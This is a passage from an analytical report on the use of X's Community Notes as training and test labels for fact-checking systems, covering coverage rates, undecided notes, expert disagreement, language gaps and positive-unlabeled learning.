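| "The navy committed piracy when it seized the ship." | In the law of the sea, piracy generally means acts by private ships | Factual error or missing context | In the legal sense, yes; in everyday speech, perhaps not |

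The statistic that most people who died were vaccinated is the most dangerous case for a training set, because the claim is true. If 90,000 of 100,000 people are vaccinated, 1 in 1,000 unvaccinated people dies, and vaccination cuts that risk by 80%, there will be 10 deaths among the unvaccinated and 18 among the vaccinated. The vaccinated account for 64% of deaths even though the vaccine works well. Readers need the note because the post implies that vaccines are useless. But a program that learns to label the post "false" learns to reject a correct number, when the false part is the implied conclusion.

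The literal claim in a satirical post is false, so a "false" label is technically right. But a system trained on such labels may treat jokes and lies alike, and a tester learns little from its score about whether it can detect deception. With the forecast, nobody can check whether it is true when contributors write the note. A label given in October records that the forecast was poorly supported, and the label may turn out wrong in December. In the piracy example, people can agree on every fact about the ship and still disagree about whether the word applies. Raters may like the note because it explains the legal definition, even if they haven't decided whether the poster meant the word in its legal sense.

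Wack and Warren looked for such cases among real notes. Of the 968 posts in their study with a displayed note, Grok had judged 152 true, and these carried 171 displayed notes. An AI model, Claude, coded what each note objected to, and no human checked the coding:

| What the note objects to | Notes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The central claim is false | 98 | 57.3% |
| Framing or implication, while the facts stand | 35 | 20.5% |
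| Missing context, with the facts uncontested | 11 | 6.4% |
| The claim was accurate but events have overtaken it | 10 | 5.8% |
| A subsidiary detail, while the central claim stands | 8 | 4.7% |
| Other, or no category | 9 | 5.3% |

In this group, 37.4% of the notes do not dispute the post's central claim. One says that "the core story is true" before correcting two lesser facts. These notes appeared on 58 posts, or 6.0% of all posts with a displayed note. If the coding is right, a dataset that marked the central claim of every noted post false would mislabel at least 6.0% of them. The real share is probably higher, because Wack and Warren did not code the notes on posts for which Grok gave a mixed verdict, and missing context and misleading framing should be common among those posts.

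The 98 notes that call the central claim false directly contradict Grok, so either the note or Grok is wrong, and the study does not establish which. Even if Grok were right every time, these notes would be wrong on only about a tenth of the posts with a displayed note. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports a similar result from an early version of Renault and colleagues' study, in which Grok and Perplexity rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that notes had called misleading. Some of these disagreements will be errors by the AI programs. In others, as with the vaccination statistic, the note and the chatbot can both be right because they answer different questions.

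Splitting a post into single claims reduces the problem. A program can then mark the statistic true and the implied conclusion false, if it correctly identifies which of them the note disputes. *CommunityFact* takes this approach and includes a human audit of the resulting labels.

### Experts disagree too

Dataset builders could pay professional fact-checkers instead of using notes, but professional labels are noisy too. Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate posts that users had asked both Grok and Perplexity to check. In the September 2026 version of their study, now called *Fact-checking using AI*, the professionals rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain and agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, as Wack and Warren report. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. In an earlier version with 100 posts, agreement was 64.0% among the professionals,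 54.5% for Grok and 57.7% for Perplexity.

A simple calculation shows what 59.3% means for a test set. Assume that each post has one right answer out of three, that each expert finds it with probability *q*, and that experts err independently and choose either wrong answer equally often. Two experts agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake, so their rate of agreement is

$$q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{2}$$

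Setting this equal to 0.593 gives a *q* of about 0.75. Under these assumptions, one expert would mislabel a quarter of posts, so a flawless system would score only 75% against that expert's labels. Taking the majority of three experts would raise the share of correct labels to about 84%. On another 7% of posts, all three would choose different answers, leaving no majority.

The assumptions are crude. Some posts probably have no single right answer, as in the piracy example, and experts who read the same sources will make some of the same mistakes. Disagreement is also milder when one expert says "false" and another "uncertain" than when one says "false" and another "true". The milder kind was more common among the AI programs. Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts both rated and opposite verdicts on 13.6%. On the remaining third or so, one rated the post "true" or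 "false" and the other "uncertain".

How much experts disagree depends heavily on the posts. In Pilarski and colleagues' data, when several users replied to the same post with links to professional fact-checks, an average of 97.9% of the verdicts matched the majority. But fact-checkers had already chosen to investigate those claims, and some of the replies may have linked to the same article. Professionals agree much less on posts that no fact-checker has chosen, and people bring many such posts to chatbots. Displayed notes cover both kinds of post, so a fair comparison between notes and experts would need several experts to rate the same noted posts, with "uncertain" as a possible answer.

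## Why most notes never get a decision

Most accuracy checks cover displayed notes, a small part of what contributors write. Wack and Warren counted 267,538 notes with Helpful status among the 3,133,544 in the 1 October 2026 release, or 8.5%. The rate is 10.6% among the 2,518,443 notes that call a post misleading, the only kind that X can display.

Most notes without Helpful status are undecided rather than rejected. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose data now run to 1 June 2026, found that 9.4% of notes have Helpful status and 87.1% have Needs More Ratings status. The other 3.5% have Not Helpful status, so about 25 notes have no decision for every one that raters have rejected.

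### Why published rates differ

Some researchers measure the share of notes that reach Helpful status, and others measure the share of posts with at least one such note. The share of posts is higher because a post can have several notes and needs only one to be rated Helpful. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported that 12.5% of posts with a proposed note had one that reached Helpful status. Mohammadi and colleagues reported 13.55% over the programme's first four years.

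The number of Helpful notes also depends on whether a researcher counts notes that ever had that status or only those that have it now. In Chuai and colleagues' data, X had displayed 43,782 of 437,396 notes at some point, but 13,202 of those later lost Helpful status.

| What is counted | Period | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes, Helpful at the time of the release | January 2021 to October 2026 | 8.5% | Wack and Warren |
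| Notes calling a post misleading, Helpful at the time of the release | January 2021 to October 2026 | 10.6% | Wack and Warren |
| Notes that were ever Helpful | November 2022 to July 2024 | 10.0% | Chuai and colleagues |
| Notes that became Helpful and stayed so | November 2022 to July 2024 | 7.0% | Chuai and colleagues |
| Posts with a note, at least one of them Helpful | Up to October 2024 | 12.5% | De and colleagues |

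De and colleagues also write that 91% of posts with a proposed note never get one displayed. That would mean 9% do, which conflicts with the paper's other figure of 12.5%. They do not explain the difference.

The share of notes rated Helpful depends on the period studied. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that it has broadly declined since May 2024. Chopra (2025), in *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*, reported on the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas' analysis of 1.76 million notes. X displayed 9.5% of English notes from 2023 but 4.9% of those from early 2025. The rate for Spanish notes rose from 3.6% to 7.1% over the same period.

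Wack and Warren's yearly counts show that the decline is not explained by harsher raters or by more "not misleading" notes, which can never qualify. The share of "Helpful" ratings on notes that call a post misleading rose from 60.5% for notes written in 2024 to 67.1% for those written in 2026. "Not misleading" notes fell from about 24% of new notes in 2024 to about 14% in 2026, which should have raised the overall rate. A single bot-like account that flagged cryptocurrency scams did lower the English rate. It had submitted more than 43,000 notes by March 2025, and X displayed 3.1% of them.

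Meta, like X, has displayed few of the notes its contributors proposed. The share was only 6%, according to Laprevotte, who cites the Oversight Board's March 2026 assessment of Meta's plans to expand its system. Meta's scoring is closed, so outsiders cannot work out why the share is so low.

### Too few ratings

Laprevotte estimated how many undecided notes need only more ratings. Of the 529,847 undecided notes that met every condition of X's Core model except the required note intercept of 0.40, 178,783 (33.7%) had an average residual above 0.40, so they would reach the threshold if enough people rated them the same way.

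If X displayed all of these notes, the number of displayed notes would grow by two-thirds and the Helpful rate would rise from 8.5% to about 14%. This is probably an upper limit, because X's filters on the reasons raters tick would still block some of the notes, and later raters might be less enthusiastic than the early ones.

Most of these notes will never get the missing ratings. Laprevotte found that, of the 152,749 that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% had received no ratings after their first day from contributors whose ratings count, and 68.8% had received none after the third day. A researcher who waits for a later snapshot will therefore find most of the same notes still undecided.

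Ratings have also stopped keeping up with notes. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, found that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, while the total number of ratings stayed about the same and ratings per note fell by 35%. AI note writers add to the number of notes, although Miller and colleagues report that they also raise the number of Helpful notes and use ratings more efficiently. X's Gaussian scorer eases the shortage because it needs fewer ratings. The net effect of these changes is unclear, but Laprevotte's data show that X displayed 10.7% of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, which does not look like a collapse.

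Raters also concentrate on a few notes. In Wack and Warren's sample of posts that users had asked Grok to check, the 7,944 notes calling a post misleading had a mean of 186 ratings and a median of 56. Even though these posts had drawn enough attention for someone to question them, 8.4% of the notes had fewer than the five ratings that X requires. Elsewhere, according to Chopra, thousands of notes have no ratings.

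### Disagreement between the sides

More ratings would not help the other 351,064 notes in Laprevotte's count, because their average residual is 0.40 or less. Some are poor notes, and others divide raters. The count leaves out the most slanted notes, which fail the Core model's limit on the note factor, so it understates how many notes stay undecided because the two sides disagree.

Wack and Warren's data suggest where each problem is worst. They divided the questioned posts into five equal groups by number of likes. Among posts with at least one note, X displayed a note on about 19% in the second-lowest group, 27% in the middle group, 24% in the next and 18% in the most-liked group. The share was lowest in the bottom group, but only about 70 posts there had any note. Notes on obscure posts probably lack raters, while notes on the most popular posts probably have plenty of raters who disagree.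 Trump's mugshot post, with 90 notes and none displayed, is an extreme case. The pattern is only suggestive, because Wack and Warren counted likes months after X displayed the notes, and a displayed note tends to reduce a post's later likes.

Disagreement among raters sometimes keeps wrong notes from being displayed. Notes calling a post misleading had a median of 79 ratings when Grok had judged the post true, compared with 45 when Grok had judged it false. The notes on posts judged true had a lower share of "Helpful" ratings, at 47.8% against 54.7%, and X displayed fewer of them. They had more than enough ratings, and many of them were probably wrong.

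Other undecided notes are accurate. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites two attempts to measure how many good notes the system holds back. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in 2024 that X never showed 74% of the notes on the US presidential election that the Center had identified as accurate. Truong and colleagues (2025) simulated raters whose behaviour matched the real distributions of ratings, and found that X's method left more than 40% of helpful notes undisplayed, rising to 80% in more polarized simulations. Both estimates depend on how the researchers decided which notes were good, and election claims are especially hard for a system that requires agreement across political lines.

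### Claims that raters avoid

Another possible cause, proposed by Wack, Warren and Alam, is that raters skip notes on claims that take effort to check. They collected posts about COVID-19 vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025 that a contributor had proposed a note calling misleading. They showed 15 of these posts, without the notes, to each of 382 US adults recruited through the paid survey site Prolific. Two people judged each post on five-point scales for how believable the claim was and how hard it would be to fact-check. After the team dropped posts that neither judge saw as a claim about vaccines, 2,250 remained, and 155 of them (6.9%) had a Helpful note.

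X had displayed a note on 9.3% of the posts that participants judged easiest to check and on 5.0% of those they judged hardest. The odds of a displayed note fell by about 19% with each step up the difficulty scale, after adjustment for likes, reposts and the poster's followers. Harder claims were also more plausible. When Wack and colleagues averaged the judgments for each post, the rate of displayed notes was 10.5% for easy claims and 4.6% for claims that were both hard to check and plausible, which made up 22% of the sample.

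The team then looked for where the notes failed. Contributors proposed as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, but the best-supported note on each post received about 6.5 fewer ratings for every step up the difficulty scale. Most of the missing ratings were "Helpful" ones, and the number of "Not Helpful" ratings did not change significantly. More disagreement among raters should have increased the "Not Helpful" ratings, so notes on hard claims seem to have failed because fewer people rated them.

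Wack and colleagues tested some other possible explanations for this pattern. Notes on hard claims might be worse, and the data partly support this. Those notes had fewer links, and raters more often marked them as missing key points, but did not mark them "Incorrect" more often. Hard claims might also be true more often, in which case raters would be right to hold back. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 check every post with web search, and it did not rate the harder posts significantly more likely to be true.

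The weakest part of the study is the measure of difficulty. The two people who judged the same post barely agreed, with a reliability of 0.075 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Such random error usually hides an effect rather than creates one, so the true difference may be larger than measured. But nobody can say with confidence which posts were hard. The participants were also not Community Notes raters, and the study covers a single topic. "Laziness" is only one interpretation of why fewer people rated these notes. Raters may have felt unqualified to judge them, or fewer raters may have seen them.

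### Small languages

To get a decision, a note needs raters who read its language. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) used an automatic classifier to sort 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 by language. The classifier identified 79 languages, and the five most common accounted for more than 90% of the notes.

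| Languages, by number of notes | Helpful | Helpful or Not Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 notes (15 languages) | 10.9% | 13.72% |
| 100 to 999 notes | 7.34% | 9.95% |
| Fewer than 100 notes (48 languages) | None in 42 of the 48 | – |

The 10.9% is a simple average in which Persian, with 1,019 notes, counts as much as English, with 413,950. Weighting each language by its number of notes gives about 9.0%. The average also hides a wide range:

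| Language | Notes | Helpful | Needs More Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 1,818 | 24.26% | 74.75% |
| Turkish | 14,621 | 16.50% | 80.45% |
| Japanese | 58,776 | 11.55% | 85.22% |
| English | 413,950 | 7.81% | 88.06% |
| German | 14,891 | 7.14% | 89.82% |
| Polish | 5,523 | 5.83% | 92.64% |

The number of contributors does not fully explain a language's Helpful rate. English has by far the most contributors and one of the lower rates, while Serbian, with 494 note writers, has the highest. Part of the reason may be that X's separate scoring models for newer countries and non-English-speaking communities make Helpful status easier to reach. A Helpful label in Serbian may therefore rest on weaker evidence than one in English. Stewart and colleagues found that these models seem to help only languages with more than about 100 notes. Every language above that number had at least 1% of its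 notes rated Helpful, while most languages below it had none.

The figures for the smallest languages are rough. Stewart and colleagues accepted the classifier's best guess for every note, however low its confidence. When they required 90% confidence, 299,695 notes were left without a language label. Some notes labeled as being in rare languages are probably misclassified. Still, a researcher who wants labels in a language with only a few dozen notes will usually find no Helpful notes.

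### Attempts to recover undecided notes

Laprevotte tested whether X could display more notes using the ratings it already has. The proposed method compares each new note with notes that X accepted or rejected in the past. It describes a note by eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint scale:

- the strength of the support, adjusted for how lenient each rater usually is
- the strength of the opposition, adjusted in the same way
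- the number of ratings
- the number of ratings from people far out on that side

To qualify, a new note must do at least as well on all eight numbers as at least five notes that X had already given Helpful status. No rejected note can have done at least as well as the new one on all eight. The new note also needs support equal to at least about eight typical ratings, and it must still qualify when one imaginary, strongly opposed rating is added.

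The test replayed the public ratings in the order they arrived. Notes written before 10 November 2025 served as the past decisions, and the test set was the 857,256 notes written from then until 30 August 2026. X had displayed 91,670 of these. The method selected 105,019, of which X had also displayed 69,074 and the other 35,945 were new. X later gave Not Helpful status to only 31 of the new ones. If X had displayed the new ones as well, the share of notes displayed would have risen from 10.7% to 14.9%.

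Laprevotte judged quality by the ratings of randomly picked users, on notes that had at least three of these ratings. Of the "Helpful" and "Not Helpful" ratings, 85.8% were "Helpful" on notes that only the new method selected and 86.5% on notes that only X displayed, so the two sets were about equally good. But the notes that only X displayed were its most contested choices. The share was 92.0% on notes that both selected and 90.8% on all of X's displayed notes.

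The added notes were also less stable. About a third of the notes the method selected before their status locked no longer met its conditions at locking. If X waited until then to decide, the method would add 22,351 notes, and these scored 91.0%, in line with X's own. Few of the added notes had enough random ratings to grade, only 635 of 11,498 in one comparison at locking.

In Laprevotte's simulations, adding the new method made it harder for people to remove displayed notes by manipulation but easier to get undecided notes displayed. One established account could remove 5.6% of displayed notes, down from 24.4% under the Core model alone. Five cooperating accounts could get 17.7% of undecided notes displayed, up from 4.0%. A replay also cannot show how raters would have reacted to seeing these notes in public.

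De and colleagues instead rewrote the notes. They suspected that good notes fail to get a decision because each is one-sided in tone or contains only part of the relevant information. In one of their examples, a post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One contributor explained that a Supreme Court ruling stood in the way, another said bluntly that it would not happen, and a third described a real plan to keep medical debt off credit reports. None of the three notes had a decision. A "Supernote" merges such notes into one.

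One system uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to write 100 candidate notes from a post's undecided notes. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how a random group of raters would judge each candidate, and X's formula turns the predictions into a score. The system discards candidates that are argumentative, speculative or too long, or that add links not found in any of the original notes. It then picks the highest-scoring candidate that remains.

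De and colleagues tested the Supernotes on 100 posts with 42 participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. Under X's formula, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the best existing notes 0.24. Both averages are below the 0.40 needed for display, but the scores are rough because each note had only about five ratings. The team tested only posts for which its own model predicted that the Supernote would pass 0.40 and beat the existing notes, so the 75.2% applies to promising cases and not to undecided notes in general.

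Supernotes could help only some posts, because merging requires several notes. The experiment used posts with at least three notes, but the median post in Wack and colleagues' vaccine sample had one. A Supernote would also be a new text with its own ratings, so a researcher would gain a label for the merged note while the original notes stayed undecided.

### What an undecided note means as a label

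For a researcher, Needs More Ratings is a missing label, and treating it as negative causes large errors. Laprevotte counts 178,783 undecided notes with ratings good enough for Helpful status. In Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues' data, only about 96,000 notes (3.5%) have Not Helpful status. A researcher who counted every undecided note as unhelpful would therefore put nearly twice as many well-rated notes in the negative class as notes that raters had rejected, along with a couple of million other undecided notes.

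Dropping the undecided notes avoids that error but creates a milder one, because the remaining notes come disproportionately from claims that are easy to check and subjects on which the two political sides can agree. This can inflate test scores. Suppose contributors write notes on 1,000 easy false claims and 1,000 that are plausible and hard to check, and X displays notes at the rates Wack and colleagues found, 10.5% and 4.6%. The test set then contains 105 easy claims and 46 hard ones. A fact-checking program that gets 90% of easy claims and 60% of hard ones right would score 81% on this set, but only 75% on all 2,000 claims.

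Researchers can correct for some of this by giving more weight to decided notes from underrepresented languages or rating counts, since the public files contain each note's text and ratings. Weighting fails for the 42 languages without a single Helpful note, because there is nothing to weight. It also fails when the gaps depend on something the files do not record, such as how hard a claim is to check. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and the only remedy is to have people judge a random sample of undecided notes.

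## Why most posts have no label, and why accurate posts cannot get one

Most posts on X never get a note. Even among posts that users doubted enough to ask an AI system about, X displays a note on about one in thirty. All of those notes mark the post as misleading, because X does not give Helpful status to notes that defend a post. A researcher training a fact-checker on these notes therefore gets a few examples of false posts and none of true ones.

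### How many doubted posts have a note

Wack and Warren measured coverage on posts that somebody had already questioned. They took a 10% random sample of the replies from January and February 2026 in which a user asked Grok something like "is this true" or "fact-check this", which gave them 47,899 requests about 39,186 posts. They dropped posts that were no longer online by August. They also dropped posts that were themselves replies, because contributors rarely write notes on those. One of the 5,384 replies in the sample had a displayed note. They then looked up the remaining 29,294 posts in the Community Notes release of 1 October 2026, which gave contributors at least seven months to write a note on each.

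| | Posts | Share of posts | Share of all likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 24,729 | 84.4% | 66.4% |
| At least one note | 4,565 | 15.6% | 33.6% |
| A displayed note | 968 | 3.3% | 5.3% |

Contributors are more likely to write notes on popular posts, which is why posts with notes account for a disproportionate share of likes. Among the fifth of posts with the fewest likes, 1.2% had a note. Among the fifth with the most, 34.4% did, but X displayed one on only 6.2% of them.

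*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found lower coverage in a wider sample. It covered 69,157 posts that users had put to Grok between March and May 2025 for any purpose, including jokes, translations and arguments about football. Only 4.9% of these posts had a note, though users had requested one on 11.2%. Among posts that users asked Grok to verify, 10.0% had a note and 2.2% had a Helpful one. Wack and Warren's figures, including replies, are 13.3% and 2.8%. The results agree fairly well, given that the two teams used different sampling methods and data from almost a year apart.

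Both teams started from posts that might be true or false, but other researchers have picked out false or harmful posts first and then looked for notes on them. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 such posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which hit the United States in 2024. The posts had more than 111 million views in total. X displayed a note on 10% of them, and half of the rest had a proposed note that never got enough support. The team also collected 50 posts with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Just over 20% of those had a displayed note. Fewer than 15% of the rest had a proposed note, so most of these had no label because nobody had written a note.

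The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (2025) found even less coverage in 100 misleading X posts about extreme weather, 99 of which had neither a fact-check nor a note. These samples are small and the analysts chose the posts, so the exact rates are unreliable. Finding displayed notes on 5 of 50 posts, for instance, is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%. Still, none of the samples suggests that X displays notes on more than a minority of false posts, even widely seen ones.

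### Notes that defend a post

Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts in Wack and Warren's sample and judged 51.4% of them true. A fifth of all the posts for which the team recovered an answer got a mixed verdict. If Grok is right, people who doubt a post are often doubting something correct, and a dataset that reflected their questions would need roughly as many true examples as false ones.

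Contributors do write notes on accurate posts. Wack and Warren's sample contains 2,981 notes marked "not misleading" on 1,557 posts, or 27.3% of all notes on those posts. X displayed none of them. In the full release, 19.6% of notes are marked "not misleading", and only two of these have Helpful status, both from the 2021 pilot.

During the pilot, Twitter gave statuses to both "misleading" and "not misleading" notes. In March 2022 it stopped giving them to "not misleading" notes, explaining that raters often marked these as unneeded. It revised the rating form on 3 October 2022 and began giving these notes statuses again in some circumstances, then more broadly from 25 November, but they still cannot earn Helpful status. According to the program's guide, X plans to allow this as it continues to evaluate how well the ranking works.

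Wack and Warren's counts give only weak support to the reason Twitter gave. They measured how often raters who chose "Not Helpful" ticked that the post did not need a note. For notes written in 2021, the share was 4.2% on "not misleading" notes and 17.4% on notes calling a post misleading. For 2022 notes, the shares were 11.2% and 49.4%. The 2022 figure for "not misleading" notes is probably too low, because the October form no longer offered that option for them. But raters had raised that objection far more often against notes calling a post misleading, which X continued to display.

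In the scoring code, two rules can promote a note to Helpful status, and both are set to apply only to notes that call the post misleading. A note that calls the post "not misleading" therefore cannot become Helpful, and its highest possible status is Needs More Ratings. It can still be rejected, because the three general rules for rejecting notes apply to both kinds, and another rule rejects only low-scoring "not misleading" notes.

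High ratings on a "not misleading" note are weak evidence that the post is true, so a researcher who ignored note status and looked for well-liked notes in the ratings file would not reliably find accurate posts. Raters marked "not misleading" notes "Helpful" in 60.6% of ratings, against 50.0% for notes that called the same posts misleading. But contributors wrote about as many "not misleading" notes on posts that Grok judged false (1,037) as on posts it judged true (1,046), and the notes on false posts received a slightly higher share of "Helpful" ratings (62.2% against 58.6%). One likely reason is that many of these notes argue against someone else's correction, and corrections are more common on false posts.

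Wack and Warren recommend that platforms try displaying notes that confirm accurate posts, provided those notes meet the same standard of agreement across viewpoints. That standard might separate good confirmations from partisan defences better than the raw percentages do, but they did not compute bridging scores for these notes, so their data cannot show whether it would. If X lifted the exclusion, the new Helpful labels would need their own accuracy check before anyone used them to identify true posts.

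Professional fact-checkers rarely give true verdicts either. In the 39 organisations' reports that Wack and Warren used for comparison, 8.0% of the claims had a true verdict. Among the 26 organisations that had published at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. Wisconsin Watch was the exception at 73.7%, because it answers yes-or-no questions from readers. Fact-checkers who choose their own claims mostly choose false ones, as Community Notes contributors do.

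### Counting unlabeled posts as accurate

Since no note can mark a post accurate, a researcher may be tempted to treat every post without a displayed note as accurate. Wack and Warren's sample shows how badly this goes wrong. Suppose that Grok's 19,042 true or false verdicts are correct. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true, which gives roughly these counts:

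| | Displayed note, so labeled "misleading" | No displayed note, so labeled "accurate" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok judged false | 648 | 8,609 | 9,257 |
| Grok judged true | 152 | 9,633 | 9,785 |
| Total | 800 | 18,242 | 19,042 |

The labels are wrong for 93% of the false posts. Almost half of the "accurate" class, 8,609 of 18,242 posts, is false.

A detector that matched Grok's verdict on every post would flag all 9,257 false posts, but only 648 of those are labeled misleading, so its precision (the share of flagged posts with that label) would be 7%. It would agree with the labels on 54% of all posts. A program that calls every post accurate agrees with them on 95.8%, so choosing a detector by its agreement with the labels would favor this program even though it catches no false posts.

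A program trained on such labels would also learn to treat most false posts as accurate, because 8,609 of them are in the "accurate" class. The "misleading" posts are the ones on which X displayed a note, so the program would learn to predict which posts get notes, from clues such as the subject or the presence of a picture. Leaving out posts without a displayed note does not help, because only the "misleading" class remains and a program that calls everything misleading gets a perfect score.

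Grok's verdicts are only a stand-in for the truth. Wack and Warren ran two checks, one of which tested how well the AI model Claude had sorted Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Two people sorted 100 of the answers again, and each agreed with Claude on 74% of them. When both the person and Claude chose "true" or "false", they agreed at least 95% of the time, so most of the disagreement was about which answers were mixed. This check did not test whether Grok was right.

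To check Grok's verdicts, the team had Perplexity judge posts from 600 requests without seeing Grok's answers. Perplexity confirmed about four in five of the "true" and "false" verdicts. Of 167 claims on which Grok's verdict was mixed, it rated 100 accurate, so leaving out the mixed posts, as the example does, probably removes more accurate posts than false ones. Two AI systems that search the same web can make the same mistakes, and Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers much less often than with Perplexity.

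These errors barely change the size of the problem. If Perplexity's corrections applied to the whole sample, about 8,930 posts would be false, and the 800 displayed notes could cover at most about 9% of them. The conclusion hardly depends on the AI systems, because X displayed a note on only 800 of the 19,042 posts. Those notes could cover half of the false posts only if no more than 1,600 posts were false, or about 8% of a collection that users had specifically asked Grok to check.

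### Which posts contributors choose

The scarcity of labels does more harm because the few labeled posts are not typical of false posts in general. One reason is that contributors choose what to write about. Pilarski and colleagues compared posts that received notes during the pilot with posts that drew replies linking to professional fact-checks. The posts with notes came from accounts with an average of 3.4 million followers, against 680,000 for the other group, and had almost five times as many likes. They were also more often the first post in a conversation (86%, against 44%). Because the two sets of posts hardly overlapped, they concluded that researchers should not build a misinformation dataset from a single kind of fact-checking.

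The pilot had only a few thousand note writers, all in the United States, but writers have continued to favor visible posts. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the number of replies to a post was the strongest predictor of whether it had a note. After adjustment for replies, likes and reposts, posts from accounts with more followers were less likely to have notes. Writers may therefore have favored large accounts earlier mostly because of the attention those accounts' posts attract.

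Requests from users could direct contributors to posts they would otherwise miss. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the 5.9 million requests that users made about 2.4 million posts between July 2024 and May 2025. X alerted its top note writers only when a post had at least five requests, and just 6.3% of the posts reached that number. The team retrieved 98,685 such posts in English, and 53.6% of them had a note. This coverage is far higher than in the Grok samples, but the posts came from unusually prominent accounts, with a median of about 327,000 followers. The team estimated that requests had prompted a note from a top writer on only about 12% of the posts.

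Whether a requested post was misleading made little difference to whether it got a note. Chuai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each post from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (misleading), and the average was 0.405 for posts with a note and 0.389 for posts without one. In a check, the model agreed with trained student assistants on 80% of posts, so rating errors may hide some of the difference. Topic and format mattered more. The odds of a note were 29% lower for political posts than for others, and 23% higher for posts with images or video than for text-only posts.

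Wack and Warren's figures by subject show that contributors and raters each shift the mixture:

| Subject | Any note | Displayed note | Displayed note, among posts Grok judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and AI | 15.2% | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| Health and medicine | 21.7% | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| Economy and business | 11.1% | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| War and geopolitics | 15.5% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Politics and government | 20.2% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
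| Sports | 11.3% | 1.9% | 4.6% |

Contributors wrote notes on a fifth of the political posts, but X displayed relatively few of those notes, probably because raters divide along party lines. Economic posts had few notes to begin with. Chuai and colleagues instead found that political posts were less likely to have notes, possibly because their sample included only posts that had already collected five requests. Users request notes on political posts very often, so contributors may write many political notes and still leave a large share of those requests unanswered. The subject labels are rough, since a keyword search assigned them and 12,106 of the 29,294 posts matched no subject.

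### Learning from one kind of label

Learning from positive and unlabeled data is a machine-learning approach for datasets in which only some examples of one class have labels. For Community Notes, the "positive" posts are the false ones. Those with a displayed note are labeled, and the unlabeled posts are a mixture of true posts and false posts that never received one. This approach suits notes better than treating unlabeled posts as accurate, because it accounts for the false posts among them.

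The simplest version makes two assumptions. One is that every labeled post really is positive. The other is that the labeled posts are a random sample of all the positives, which researchers call "selected completely at random". Let *y* = 1 mean that a post is false, *s* = 1 that it has a displayed note, and *x* whatever the program can see of the post, such as its text. The random-sample assumption is

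$$\Pr(s=1 \mid y=1, x) = c$$

where *c* is a constant, the same for every kind of false post. Since only false posts have labels under the other assumption, it follows that

$$\Pr(s=1 \mid x) = c \cdot \Pr(y=1 \mid x)$$

The left side is the chance that a post has a displayed note, which an ordinary classifier can learn from the labels. Dividing it by *c* gives the chance that the post is false. In the worked example, 648 of the 19,042 posts, or 3.4%, are false and have a displayed note. Dividing 3.4% by a *c* of 0.07 gives 48.6%, the share of posts Grok judged false. The method recovers the right total even though 93% of the false posts have no label.

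However, someone with only the notes could not tell that *c* is 0.07. The same 3.4% labeling rate would result if half of all posts were false and X labeled 7% of them, or if a tenth were false and X labeled 34%. Finding *c* requires either further assumptions or a set of independently checked posts.

A bigger problem is that *c* is not constant. In the table by subject, X displayed a note on 10.0% of the false posts about technology and 5.5% of those about politics. Grok judged 44.5% of technology posts false, so 4.45% of all technology posts are false and have a displayed note. Dividing by 0.07 gives an estimate of 64% false. For politics, Grok judged 48.0% false, so 2.64% are false with a displayed note, which gives an estimate of 38%. The method would make technology posts look far less reliable than political ones, although Grok judged slightly more of the political posts false. The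 technology figures depend on only about 55 posts with a displayed note, so the exact size of the error is uncertain.

The assumption that labeled examples are a random sample of all positives is called "selected completely at random," a name that *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) credits to Elkan and Noto (2008). The 2020 paper says real data often break this assumption. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that the labeled examples are often those that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Notes fit that description closely, since raters who usually disagree are more likely to agree on an obvious falsehood.

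The other assumption, that every labeled post is false, is also wrong. In the worked example, Grok judged 152 of the 800 posts with a displayed note (19%) to be true. Even if Grok is wrong about most of them, some labeled posts are accurate, because some notes only add context.

A weaker assumption lets the chance of a label vary with the post. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, calls this chance the propensity score:

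$$e(x) = \Pr(s=1 \mid y=1, x)$$

In one of the survey's examples, whether a sick person sees a doctor and gets diagnosed depends on the severity of the symptoms and the person's social and economic position. If researchers know those influences, they can give more weight to the kinds of patients who rarely see a doctor. With the same weighting, each false political post with a displayed note would count as about 18 false political posts (1 divided by 0.055), and each false technology post with one would count as 10.

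This correction requires propensity scores, which can't be calculated from the public notes files alone. Those files list only posts that have notes or requests, and most posts have neither. To estimate the scores, a researcher would have to collect posts from X independently, have people check a random sample of perhaps 100 on each subject, and compare the estimated number of false posts with the number of displayed notes. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for selection bias improved their classifiers even when they did not know how the selection worked, but they ran their tests before Community Notes existed.

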